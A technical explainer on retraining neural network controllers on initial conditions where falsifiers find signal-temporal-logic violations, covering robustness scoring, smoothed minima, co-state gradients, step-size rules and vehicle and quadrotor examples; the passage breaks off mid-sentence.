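# Retraining neural network controllers on the initial conditions where they fail

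## Initial conditions, specifications and the search for failures

A neural network controller steers a physical system. It receives measurements of the system's state, such as a drone's position and velocity, and returns a control action, such as a thrust or a tilt angle. Engineers usually train these controllers in simulation, and a trained controller often works from most of the system's possible starting states but fails from a few. Retraining on failures is a family of methods for correcting those failures. A search procedure looks for a starting state from which the system violates a written requirement, and a training procedure then changes the network's weights to correct that failure. The two steps alternate until the search finds no more failures or the attempt has to stop.

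Yaghoubi (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Optimization Based Verification and Synthesis for Safe Autonomy*, gives a practical reason for using neural network controllers. Model predictive control, a common alternative, solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which becomes too slow for systems with many state variables. Storing precomputed answers in a lookup table takes too much memory. A trained network computes its action quickly, but an engineer can tell little from its weights about what the whole system will do.

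### The closed loop

The controller and the system it steers, run together, form a closed loop: each action changes the next state, and the next state determines the next action. In discrete time, with steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a last step T, three lines describe it:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = N(x(t), W)

x(0) ∈ X0

Here x(t) is the state, a list of numbers; u(t) is the action; f is the model of the physics over one time step; N is the network; and W is all its weights and biases. The initial set X0 contains every starting state from which the requirement must hold. Yaghoubi's version is slightly more general because the network receives a measurement computed from the state, so it also covers sensors that miss part of the state. A squashing function on the network's last layer keeps each action within the range the motors or rudders allow.

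These equations are deterministic, so once W is fixed, the initial state determines the whole trajectory x(0), x(1), ..., x(T). Every point of X0 therefore either passes or fails, and the search for failures is a search over X0.

A standard test problem for aircraft has this form. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the benchmarks in a yearly friendly competition between testing tools. An F-16 model with 16 continuous variables starts with a roll angle between 36 and 51 degrees, a steep nose-down pitch between 63 and 72 degrees, and a yaw angle within a 45-degree range. An automatic recovery system (a conventional state machine, not a neural network) must keep the altitude above zero for 15 seconds. The problem includes no pilot input or wind, so the tools search only the three starting angles for a combination that makes the aircraft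 crash.

### Why a good average is not enough

A natural way to train a controller is to assume a probability distribution over starting states and maximise the expected score under it, as Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) do in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*. This goal is sensible if an occasional failure is tolerable, but poor if the requirement has to hold from every starting state.

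Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sampled starts score +1 and ten score −2, where a negative score means failure. The average is 0.97. A change in the weights then raises the 990 good starts to 1.05 and lowers the ten bad ones to −4. The average rises to almost 1, so the training procedure accepts the change even though the failures are now twice as severe.

Yaghoubi separates this problem from a second one, which is that a finite sample may contain no failing starts. This would remain a problem even if training focused on the worst sample. If the failing starts fill one thousandth of X0, then 1,000 independent uniform draws miss them all with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. A regular grid is impractical in higher dimensions, since ten points along each of six axes require a million simulations.

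### Writing the requirement down

Both training and search need a requirement precise enough for a computer to score. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its smallest units, called predicates, are inequalities of the form μ(x(t)) > 0, where x(t) is the state at time t. For example, "more than 2 m from the obstacle" becomes μ(x) = distance to the obstacle − 2. "Not", "and" and "or" combine predicates, and temporal operators apply them over an interval of time. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every step of the interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one step or more. Both are special cases of "until", which requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true.

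The specification "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the goal" then reads:

always[0,T] (distance to obstacle > 2) and eventually[0,T] (distance to goal < 1)

The brackets give the time interval. Designers can nest operators to express requirements such as "visit the first goal and, after that, the second". Every interval in the specifications considered here is finite, so a finite simulation is enough to determine whether a trajectory complies. For "always within t1 steps, eventually within t2 steps", Yaghoubi gives the necessary simulation length as t1 + t2.

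A yes-or-no verdict gives a search very little to work with, because nearly all starts return "yes" and none of them indicates where a "no" might lie. STL therefore comes with a numerical score, robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, set out the rules in the form now standard:

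- The robustness of a predicate at time t is the value μ(x(t)).
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "Or" takes the maximum of the two parts, and "and" takes the minimum.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over the time interval, and "always" takes the minimum.

Take a trajectory of three steps, with distances in metres:

| Step | Distance to obstacle | Margin over 2 m | Distance to goal | Margin under 1 m |
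|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 6 | −5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The score of the "always" part is the smallest obstacle margin, 1.5. The score of the "eventually" part is the largest goal margin, 0.4. Because the two parts are joined by "and", the score of the whole specification is the smaller of the two, min(1.5, 0.4) = 0.4. If the vehicle had passed the obstacle at 1.8 m in the last step, the score would have been −0.2, however well it reached the goal. The score always comes from one predicate at one moment, here the goal margin at step 2. Yaghoubi calls these the critical predicate and the critical time, and some search methods depend on them.

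The sign of robustness is dependable, but its size is harder to interpret. An older definition measures how far the trajectory is from the boundary of the permitted region, so any other trajectory within that distance of the original also complies. The STL version uses the value of μ directly, as Yaghoubi points out, so a designer who multiplies μ by ten gets ten times the "margin" with no gain in safety. Mixed units cause a related problem. If a requirement covers both engine speed in revolutions per minute and road speed, the numbers for one can mask the other inside a minimum or maximum. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem, and a competing tool, ForeSee, was designed largely to get round it.

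### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Training by gradients runs into another obstacle. The minimum and maximum have kinks where the critical moment jumps from one time step to another, and away from the kinks only the critical moment has any influence on the gradient. The usual remedy replaces both with smooth approximations. For numbers a₁, ..., aₙ and a constant α > 0:

softmin(a) = −(1/α) ln( exp(−αa₁) + ... + exp(−αaₙ) )

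softmax(a) = (1/α) ln( exp(αa₁) + ... + exp(αaₙ) )

As α grows, both approach the true values. The derivative of the soft minimum with respect to aᵢ is exp(−αaᵢ) divided by the sum, so every time step now has some weight in the gradient, and the step with the smallest aᵢ has the most.

The two approximations err in opposite directions. The sum inside the soft minimum includes positive terms besides the one for the true minimum, which makes the logarithm too large and, after the minus sign, the result too low. The sum is at most n times its largest term, so the error cannot exceed ln(n)/α. For the obstacle margins 7, 3 and 1.5 with α = 1, the soft minimum is about 1.30, while the true minimum is 1.5. With α = 10, the two differ by less than a millionth.

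The soft maximum overestimates the true maximum, by the same reasoning and with the same bound. This is the dangerous direction because it can make a failure look like a success. Suppose a vehicle must eventually come within 1 m of its goal, and its three recorded distances are 1.3, 1.1 and 1.05 m. The margins are −0.3, −0.1 and −0.05, so the true robustness is −0.05 and the vehicle has failed. The soft maximum with α = 10 is +0.002, so a program that checked only the sign would record a success.

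A formula that uses only minima is safe to accept if its smoothed score is positive. One containing "eventually" or "or" needs a score larger than the smoothing error. Yaghoubi states the general condition that a smoothed score above ε guarantees compliance if the smoothed and true robustness differ by less than ε. For a single "eventually" over 40 time steps with α = 100, ε is ln(40)/100, or about 0.037.

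Maxima also occur in formulas that appear to have none. In a robot navigation benchmark described in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the obstacle is a square. Staying outside it means being to its left, to its right, above it or below it, so even "always avoid" contains an "or", and its smoothed score can be too high. Scoring the final controller with the true minimum and maximum avoids this error and takes almost no extra computation, since smoothing is needed only for gradients.

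### The worst case, and a loop to approach it

With robustness as the score, the training problem becomes a search for the weights whose worst start is as good as possible:

maximise over W the minimum over x(0) ∈ X0 of ρ(x(0), W)

where ρ(x(0), W) is the robustness of the trajectory that starts at x(0) under the controller with weights W. The inner minimum is the worst-case robustness. If it is positive, the specification holds from every start in X0, a conclusion that no average supports.

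Nobody can compute the inner minimum by trying every start, because X0 normally contains infinitely many. Training therefore uses a finite list of starts, the training sample set. The minimum over that list can never be lower than the minimum over X0, so the controller always looks at least as good on its training sample set as it really is. The loop of search and retraining is an attempt to close this gap. Yaghoubi, who describes it as a two-player game, runs it as follows:

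1. Choose a training sample set from X0 and train the controller on it.
2. Search all of X0 for a start with negative robustness under the current weights. Such a start is a counterexample.
3. If the search finds none, return the controller. This is the success exit.
4. Otherwise add the counterexample to the training sample set and retrain on the enlarged set until the weights stop improving. (The thesis computes each change of weights by carrying derivatives backwards along the trajectory.)
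5. If the new counterexample still violates the specification, return failure. If not, go back to step 2.

Retraining covers the whole list of initial conditions because a change that fixes one can cause failure from another. The loop uses simulations more efficiently than a denser initial sample would. Failing initial conditions may be so rare that thousands of random draws would miss them, whereas each retraining simulation starts from a condition already known to cause trouble or from one included to keep earlier failures from returning. Success is only as reliable as the search for failures, and failure may mean that the specification is impossible to meet or only that training got stuck.

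Retraining a controller on its failures resembles adversarial training of image classifiers, which finds small changes to images that make the network mislabel them and adds the altered images to the training data. Here the search is over starting states. A starting state affects the whole trajectory, because each action changes the state on which the controller acts next.

### How falsifiers search

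A falsifier runs simulations to search for counterexamples, which are initial conditions with negative robustness.

Uniform random sampling draws starts without using the scores. Simulated annealing tries a start near the current one. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse start, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, so it can escape shallow local minima early and settle later. Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates. A widely used one, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those that scored lowest. Müller and colleagues also list the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. All of these methods treat the closed loop as a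 black box and need only to run it and read off the robustness.

If derivatives of the model are available, the falsifier can also use gradient descent to move the starting state towards lower robustness. It simulates once, finds the critical predicate μ* and the critical time t*, and computes how the state at t* depends on the starting state. In discrete time this dependence is a matrix S(t), with S(0) equal to the identity and S(t+1) = A(t)S(t), where A(t) is the derivative of one closed-loop step with respect to the state. The starting state then moves a small distance in the direction −S(t*)ᵀ∇μ*. Yaghoubi, who derives the continuous-time version, combines it with simulated annealing, alternating a batch of annealing steps to explore with a batch of gradient steps from the state annealing has reached, and halving the step length each time a step brings no improvement. Gradient descent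 alone would stop at the nearest local minimum, where the robustness may still be positive.

In the competition results, more sophisticated search methods beat random sampling on some requirements but not on others. Each tool had ten runs, with up to 1,500 simulations in most runs. One requirement for a car's automatic transmission is that the speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with throttle and brake. Random sampling never found a violation. ForeSee, which combines a tree search over the formula with CMA-ES, found one in eight runs. A tool that asks a large language model to propose inputs found one on the first simulation in all ten runs, perhaps because the requirement makes full throttle an obvious guess. But on a limit for engine speed in the same model, random sampling succeeded in every run after an average of 7.6 simulations, while ForeSee needed an average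 of 52 and failed in three runs.

The case for directed search is even weaker on the F-16 problem, which is the closest to the subject here because only the initial angles vary. Random sampling found a crash in every run, after 147 simulations on average. ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing guided partly by hand-written hints, also always succeeded but took 388. Part-X, which divides the search space into regions and models the robustness in each, found no crash in any run. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, but their results suggest running plain random sampling alongside any directed method, since it adds little computation and may find failures the directed method misses.

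### What a verifier does differently

As the F-16 result illustrates, all these searches can miss counterexamples. A verifier can prove that none exists. The usual kind for neural network controllers starts with the entire initial set and computes, step by step, a region guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop could reach from it. If that region never touches the obstacle, no trajectory from the initial set does.

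The set of reachable states cannot be computed exactly, so the computed region has to be larger than the true set, and the excess can build up from step to step. Sasaki and colleagues, who report on four verifiers and twelve benchmarks, therefore allow the verdicts "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". In a spacecraft docking problem, the simulated trajectories looked stable, but the region computed by the tool CORA grew very large over time, so the verdict was "unknown". For a cart that balances a pole, CORA produced a proof only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in every dimension.

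How hard a controller is to verify also depends on how it was trained. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same task, one trained in the ordinary way on individual states and one trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and a little over 2 seconds to verify the second.

Falsifiers and verifiers work well together. CORA begins most benchmarks by simulating random runs, as a falsifier would, and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the specification. If a run does violate it, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a failure, since rounding and step size can cause errors in an ordinary simulation. Yaghoubi proposes a similar approach to retraining, in which a falsifier runs a new search in each round and a verifier can be used at the end, once the falsifier finds no more counterexamples.

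## How failures are turned into weight changes: the method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos

A counterexample gives a starting state from which the controller fails, but it doesn't show which weights to change. The same weights act at every time step, and each action affects all later states, so a failure at step 35 may be caused by an action at step 3. In *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2019) use a falsifier to find failures and a gradient method to change the weights to correct them. The full algorithm, given in Yaghoubi's thesis, uses an evolutionary search to find initial weights, runs gradient ascent on the training sample set, and then retrains on counterexamples.

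The gradient method needs the derivatives of the physics model f, which a black-box falsifier does not. The procedure therefore suits systems whose equations an engineer can write down and differentiate.

### An evolutionary search for the first weights

Gradient ascent makes only local improvements, so its result depends on where it starts. Yaghoubi finds a starting point with CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that some falsifiers use to search over starting states. Here it searches over weights, and each candidate is a complete list of the network's weights and biases. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes what happens in one generation:

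1. Draw a population of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution with a given centre, shape and overall width.
2. Score every candidate. In this application, that means simulating the closed loop from every start in the training sample set and adding up the robustness values.
3. Rank the candidates and move the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch the distribution along the directions in which recent moves succeeded. Widen it if successive moves pointed the same way, and narrow it if they cancelled out.

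CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so it needs no derivatives. This stage can therefore use exact robustness instead of the smoothed version, even though the minimum and maximum in exact robustness are not differentiable everywhere.

Hansen's default population for n unknowns is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down. Yaghoubi uses about ten times as many. For a network with 199 weights and biases, the default is 19 candidates and Yaghoubi's formula gives 200, so training on five initial conditions takes 1,000 simulations per generation. According to Hansen, a larger population usually makes the search better at finding distant solutions but slower to converge. Slower convergence is acceptable here because the gradient stage refines the weights. In Yaghoubi's experiments, CMA-ES usually came close to good weights but did not reach them on its own.

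The weights from this stage may still fail from some starts. The search maximises the average, so it can rank a candidate that fails from one start above a candidate that passes from all of them. Starts outside the training sample set don't affect the ranking.

### From one failing trajectory to a gradient

The gradient stage begins with a single trajectory from a fixed start x(0). Its smoothed robustness, written ρ̃, is a function of the states x(0), ..., x(T), and the weights affect it only through those states. Let F(x, W) = f(x, N(x, W)) stand for one step of the closed loop. Yaghoubi attaches a vector of Lagrange multipliers λ(t+1), with one entry per state variable, to each step and adds the products to the score:

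J = ρ̃(x(0), ..., x(T)) + Σ λ(t+1)ᵀ [ F(x(t), W) − x(t+1) ], summed over t = 0, ..., T−1

Every bracket is zero on any real trajectory, so J equals ρ̃ for any multipliers. Yaghoubi and Fainekos can therefore choose the multipliers that make the gradient easy to compute.

Now change the weights by a small amount δW. The start stays fixed, but every later state shifts by some amount δx(t). Two derivatives describe how the shifts arise:

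A(t) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x)

B(t) = (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂W)

The matrix A(t), which also appears in gradient-based falsification, measures how a shift in one state carries over to the next. Part of the effect comes directly from the physics and part from the controller's response to the shifted state. B(t) measures how a change in the weights moves the next state by changing the action. To first order, the change in J is then

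δJ = Σ [ ∂ρ̃/∂x(t) + λ(t+1)ᵀA(t) − λ(t)ᵀ ] δx(t), summed over t = 1, ..., T−1

  + [ ∂ρ̃/∂x(T) − λ(T)ᵀ ] δx(T)

  + Σ λ(t+1)ᵀB(t) δW, summed over t = 0, ..., T−1

The shifts δx(t) are the awkward part, since each depends on all the earlier ones. They drop out if the multipliers make both square brackets zero:

λ(T)ᵀ = ∂ρ̃/∂x(T)

λ(t)ᵀ = λ(t+1)ᵀA(t) + ∂ρ̃/∂x(t), for t = T−1, ..., 1

The line for λ(T) is the terminal condition, and the line for λ(t) is a recursion that runs backwards from it. Control engineers call multipliers chosen in this way co-states. Only the sum over δW remains, and it contains the gradient of the score with respect to the weights:

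G = Σ λ(t+1)ᵀB(t), summed over t = 0, ..., T−1

The co-state λ(t) is the change in the final score per unit change in the state at time t, including effects through later states. Each term of G therefore multiplies the effect of the weights on the next state by the effect of that state on the score. For a small positive h, adding hG to the weights raises the score by about h|G|², which is positive unless G is zero.

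A system with one state variable and one weight makes the recursion easy to follow. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), let the controller be u(t) = −w·x(t), and require x to be below 0.3 at step 2. The robustness is then 0.3 − x(2). With w = 0.4 and a start at 1, the states are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so the robustness is −0.06 and the controller fails. Here A(t) = 1 − w = 0.6 and B(t) = −x(t). The terminal condition gives λ(2) = −1. Step 1 has no direct effect on the score, so λ(1) = −1 × 0.6 = −0.6. The gradient is

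G = λ(1)B(0) + λ(2)B(1) = (−0.6)(−1) + (−1)(−0.6) = 1.2

A step of h = 0.1 changes w from 0.4 to 0.52. The final state becomes 0.48² = 0.23 and the robustness is about 0.07, so this initial condition now passes.

One could also compute the gradient forwards, by tracking how each weight affects each state variable as the simulation proceeds. With six state variables and 199 weights, this would mean carrying 1,194 numbers from step to step, compared with six for the co-state.

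### The relation to ordinary backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, gives exactly the same G. The closed loop is equivalent to one long network in which the controller and the physics alternate T times, with the same weights in every copy of the controller. Backpropagation from the robustness at the end of this network computes the same quantities in the same order.

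*Predict Globally, Correct Locally* (2019) calls this connection well known and cites work by LeCun from 1988. *Blending Optimal Control and Biologically Plausible Learning for Noise-Robust Physical Neural Networks* (2025) derives it for discrete-time systems from the same kind of augmented objective. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proves it for residual networks, whose layers each add a correction to their input. The calculation is efficient because one backward pass with one multiplier per node replaces a sum over possibly exponentially many paths, as *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) explains for networks in general.

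The 2019 paper's subtitle, "A Lagrange Multipliers Approach", refers to a way of deriving the gradient. Automatic differentiation software would compute the same gradient without this derivation. The method is more distinctive for its worst-case objective and its use of counterexamples.

Because the gradient is the same, it has the same weaknesses. In *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, Hashemi, Hoxha, Fainekos and colleagues (2024) compare the unrolled closed loop to a recurrent network with one unit per time step. The backward recursion multiplies by A(t) at every step, so its results can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. If each multiplication scales a co-state by 0.9, about 1.5 per cent of it remains after 40 steps. A factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 45 times. Over 400 steps, the same factors give values below 10⁻¹⁸ and above 10¹⁶, which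 are unusable for training.

The function that keeps actions within their limits causes a different loss of information. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use a scaled hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly flat at both ends. When its input is 3, its slope is about 1 per cent of its slope at zero. Time steps at which the action is close to a limit therefore contribute little to G, even if a smaller action at that step would have prevented the failure.

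The smoothing of the robustness determines which time steps contribute most to the recursion. For an "always" requirement with sharpness α = 100 (the constant in the soft minimum and maximum), a time step whose margin is 0.1 above the minimum has about 0.00005 (e⁻¹⁰) times the weight of the step at the minimum. In practice, the term ∂ρ̃/∂x(t) therefore matters only at the few time steps whose margins are close to the minimum, and the co-states carry its effect back to the earlier actions that led there.

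### Combining the gradients of several starts

Each start in the training sample set has its own gradient Gᵢ, and these often disagree. Yaghoubi combines them by applying the soft minimum again, this time across the starts. If r₁, ..., rₙ are their robustness values, differentiating the soft minimum gives

ΔW = Σ kᵢGᵢ, with kᵢ = exp(−αrᵢ) / Σ exp(−αrⱼ)

The weights kᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and the start with the lowest robustness has the largest. For three starts with robustness −0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, they depend on the sharpness as follows:

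| Robustness | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.005 | almost 0 |

With α = 100, the two failing starts determine nearly the whole update. Yaghoubi suggests leaving out starts whose weight is far below the largest, since each one left out saves a backward pass. Here, leaving out the passing start would cut the number of backward passes from three to two.

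Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the same weighting for machine learning in general. They show that the objective approaches the average loss as the sharpness goes to zero and the worst-case loss as it goes to infinity. They also describe an equivalent game, in which an opponent distributes weight over the samples to make the loss as large as possible but is penalized for departing from equal weights. Greater sharpness reduces the penalty, so the opponent puts more weight on the worst samples.

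The right value of the sharpness α depends on the units of the specification. Changing every distance from metres to centimetres multiplies the robustness values by 100, which has the same effect on the weights as multiplying α by 100. An α that spreads the weight across several failing starts under one specification may put nearly all the weight on the worst start under another.

### Why training only on the worst start can go wrong

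It may seem simpler to follow the gradient of the worst start and ignore the others. Yaghoubi warns that this can make training swing back and forth between two starts. A controller with a single weight w is enough to show how. Suppose its robustness is w − 0.4 from start A and 0.6 − w from start B, so any w between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies the specification from both. Training begins at w = 0.3 with a fixed step of 0.5:

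| Update | w | Robustness from A | Robustness from B | Worst start | Change to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | A | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | B | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | A | +0.5 |

The weight alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 forever and jumps over every acceptable value. Soft-minimum weights do not fix this case. At w = 0.3 the two robustness values differ by 0.4, so with α = 100 start B has a soft-minimum weight of about e⁻⁴⁰ and the update is still +0.5. The step is too long, and a procedure that rejects steps that worsen the worst case would correct this.

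A step along the gradient for one start can also lower the worst-case robustness however short the step is. Suppose a controller has two weights, and starts A and B have equal robustness, with gradients (1, −2) and (1, 2). Changing the weights by h times A's gradient raises A's robustness by 5h and lowers B's by 3h. Changing them by h times the average gradient, (1, 0), raises both by h.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Their counterexample shows that following the gradient at a single worst-case image can increase the worst-case loss at any learning rate, which contradicts a corollary in an influential 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial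 example can leave it more sensitive to others. The remedy is again to combine the gradients of several examples.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues report faster early progress and more stable training with combined gradients on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, but the usual single-example method gave better results for one common type of network. Controllers may run into the problem late in training, because raising the lowest robustness tends to bring it level with the next lowest. In the one-weight example, the best value is w = 0.5, where A and B are tied at 0.1.

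### What the improvement proposition guarantees

Yaghoubi states as a proposition that there is a step size h̄ > 0 such that every positive step up to h̄ along the combined update ΔW raises the smoothed worst case over the training sample set. This follows because ΔW is the gradient of that quantity, and a small enough step along a nonzero gradient increases a smooth function. The proposition omits the condition that the gradient is nonzero.

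This guarantee covers only one update. Even if every update brings an improvement, training can still fail to reach success. For example, starting from −0.2, gains of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on never get beyond −0.1. The proposition also gives no value for h̄, which may be tiny, and does not cover initial conditions outside the training sample set.

The true worst case is also not guaranteed to rise at every step. Suppose starts A and B are tied, with gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4). Equal weights give the update (−1, 2). A step of length h then raises B's robustness by 11h but lowers A's by h, so the smoothed worst case rises by 5h while the true worst case falls. The fall is limited because A's weight grows as soon as A falls behind. As long as the smoothed value keeps rising, the true minimum cannot end up below its initial value by more than the smoothing error, ln(n)/α, which is about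 0.007 for two starts and α = 100.

That calculation treats each start's robustness as exact, but it is a smoothed score for a trajectory. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) compares four ways of smoothing robustness and classes the pair of formulas that Yaghoubi and Fainekos use as unsound, because the soft maximum can give a failing trajectory a positive score. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) offers an alternative whose soft maximum never exceeds the true maximum, so a positive score guarantees compliance. The difference matters less here than in a method that relies on the smoothed score throughout, because Yaghoubi and Fainekos use exact robustness in both the falsifier and the failure test.

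### How the step size adapts

Since h̄ is unknown, the algorithm finds a workable step by trial. It sets h = k|W|, where |W| is the size of the current weight vector and k is a small number carried over from the previous update. Every trial starts from the same weights W and moves in the same direction ΔW. Only the distance changes:

1. Compute the smoothed worst case at W, then at W + hΔW.
2. If the trial improves on the best value so far, store its weights, multiply k by a growth factor and try a longer step.
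3. If a longer step brings no further improvement, stop and return the stored weights.
4. If the first trial brings no improvement, multiply k by a shrinking factor and try shorter steps until one succeeds, then return the weights from that step.
5. If the permitted number of trials runs out, raise a flag that marks W as a local optimum, and return W unchanged.

Each trial needs one simulation from every start in the training sample set but no new gradient.

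In the one-weight example, this procedure breaks the cycle. The step of 0.5 from w = 0.3 leads to w = 0.8, where the worst-case robustness falls from −0.1 to −0.2, so the algorithm rejects the step. With a shrinking factor of one half, the next trial is w = 0.55. The robustness there is 0.15 from A and 0.05 from B, so the controller satisfies the specification from both.

Starting with a step that is too short also works. With a first step of 0.05 and a growth factor of 2, the trials from w = 0.3 run as follows:

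| Step | Trial w | Worst robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.05 | store, try a longer step |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | store, try a longer step |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | store, try a longer step |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | stop, return w = 0.5 |

The pseudocode in the thesis differs from this procedure in two places, apparently by mistake. When a shortened step succeeds, the code returns the stored weights without having stored the new ones. And if every permitted trial produces an improvement, the code reaches its last line, raises the local-optimum flag and returns the original weights, discarding all the progress. Anyone implementing the method from the thesis needs to correct both errors, because the flag determines when training stops.

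Even in a corrected version, the flag means only that none of the trial steps helped. W may be a local optimum, or every trial step may have been longer than h̄. With a shrinking factor of one half and ten trials, for instance, the shortest step is 1/512 of the first. High sharpness makes it more likely that the flag is raised when W is not a local optimum. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of convex losses, the curvature of the combined objective eventually grows in proportion to the sharpness. Higher curvature generally requires shorter gradient steps. The robustness of a closed loop is not convex in the weights, so the result is only a guide, but it suggests allowing more trials when α is large.

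### The retraining algorithm

Before any retraining, the algorithm trains on the original sample set. It starts with the weights from CMA-ES, then repeatedly computes ΔW and runs the step-size procedure until the local-optimum flag is set. It keeps training after the specification holds from every initial condition in the set, to widen the margin. Yaghoubi notes that an engineer who only needs compliance can stop as soon as the smallest margin on the set is positive.

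Each round of retraining begins when the falsifier finds a new counterexample. The algorithm adds it to the training sample set, clears the flag, and repeats the same two operations on the enlarged set until the flag is set again. Each round starts from the previous round's weights instead of running CMA-ES again, which saves a great deal of computation and tends to preserve what the controller already does well. It also keeps the search close to the current weights, so gradient ascent is unlikely to find a very different set of weights, even if one would satisfy the specification.

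When the flag is set, the algorithm simulates the newest counterexample again to decide whether to report failure or run another search. This test does not cover the other initial conditions in the training sample set. Suppose an older initial condition has robustness 0.02 and the new counterexample has −0.10. Retraining might change these values to −0.01 and 0.01. The step-size procedure counts this as progress because the smoothed worst case has risen from about −0.10 to about −0.01. The newest counterexample then passes the test, even though the older initial condition now fails.

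The next falsification may find that older start again. It is already in the training set, so adding it changes nothing, and gradient ascent resumes from the weights where it just got stuck. The algorithm will then probably report failure. If the falsifier misses the older start, the algorithm reports success and returns a controller that violates the specification from a start in its own training set. The same can happen with a start from the original sample that initial training never corrected. Checking the exact robustness of every start in the set before returning the controller would prevent this, and would take one simulation per start.

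The algorithm also sets no maximum number of rounds. The falsifier could keep finding new counterexamples and gradient ascent could keep correcting them, without the algorithm ever reaching either exit. Each round adds one start to the list, so later rounds require more computation. After 50 rounds from an initial set of five, every trial step needs 55 simulations. Leaving out starts with negligible weight reduces the number of backward passes but not the number of simulations, because the algorithm must simulate each start to compute the robustness that determines its weight.

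## Results on a simulated vehicle and quadrotor, and later gradient-based training

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested their method on two simulated tasks, a vehicle with an uncertain initial heading and a quadrotor with an uncertain initial position. These initial sets have only one and two dimensions, so a fine grid of simulations can cover them. After the falsifier stopped finding counterexamples for the quadrotor, they ran such a grid and found failures that the falsifier had missed.

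### A vehicle that must visit two goals in order

The vehicle has three state variables, its position (px, py) and its heading θ. The controller chooses the speed v, from 0 to 5, and the steering angle γ of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees either way. With L for the distance between the axles, the equations of motion are

dpx/dt = v cos θ,  dpy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v/L) tan γ

Every run starts at the point (6, 8) and lasts 40 steps of 0.05 seconds. The specification is

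eventually[1,40] (in Goal 1 and eventually in Goal 2) and always[1,40] (outside the obstacle)

The obstacle is a square that covers x from 1 to 4 and y from 2 to 5. Goal 1 lies just below it and Goal 2 to its right. The vehicle has little time to spare, because it can travel at most 10 units in the two seconds available, and the shortest route through both goals would be about 9.5 units long even if it could turn on the spot.

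The network has two hidden layers of five neurons, with 62 weights and biases in total. To test the gradient method alone, Yaghoubi skipped the evolutionary search, drew 20 random sets of weights and kept the best. The training samples were three headings: the two ends of the permitted range and its midpoint.

| Range of starting headings | Gradient updates needed | Times the falsifier then found counterexamples |
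|---|---|---|
| −135° to −112.5° | 8 | 0 |
| −135° to −90° | 576 | 2 |

Doubling the range multiplied the number of updates by 72. Yaghoubi observed that with the wider range, only much shorter steps raised the worst-case robustness. The layout may explain why. From any heading in the narrower range, a vehicle that drove straight would hit the obstacle, so it has to steer left. A vehicle that starts at −90 degrees would miss Goal 1 on the other side, so it has to steer right. With the wider range, the same 62 weights must therefore produce opposite corrections for starts that differ only in heading, and a long step that helps one start probably harms another.

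The wider range also puts the three training headings twice as far apart, which leaves more room for failures between them. Yaghoubi reports no grid check for the vehicle, so the only evidence that no counterexamples remain is that the falsifier found none.

### A quadrotor with a wall in its way

The quadrotor model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The controller sets the pitch θ, the roll φ and the thrust τ, which change the velocity as follows, with g = 9.81 for gravity:

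dvx/dt = g tan θ,  dvy/dt = −g tan φ,  dvz/dt = τ − g

Pitch and roll stay within 0.1 radians of level, and thrust within 2 of g. The quadrotor starts at rest on the ground, somewhere in a rectangle of 0.03 by 0.05 (3 by 5 centimetres, if the unit is the metre). A tall wall stands between it and a small goal box. The specification covers 35 steps of 0.05 seconds:

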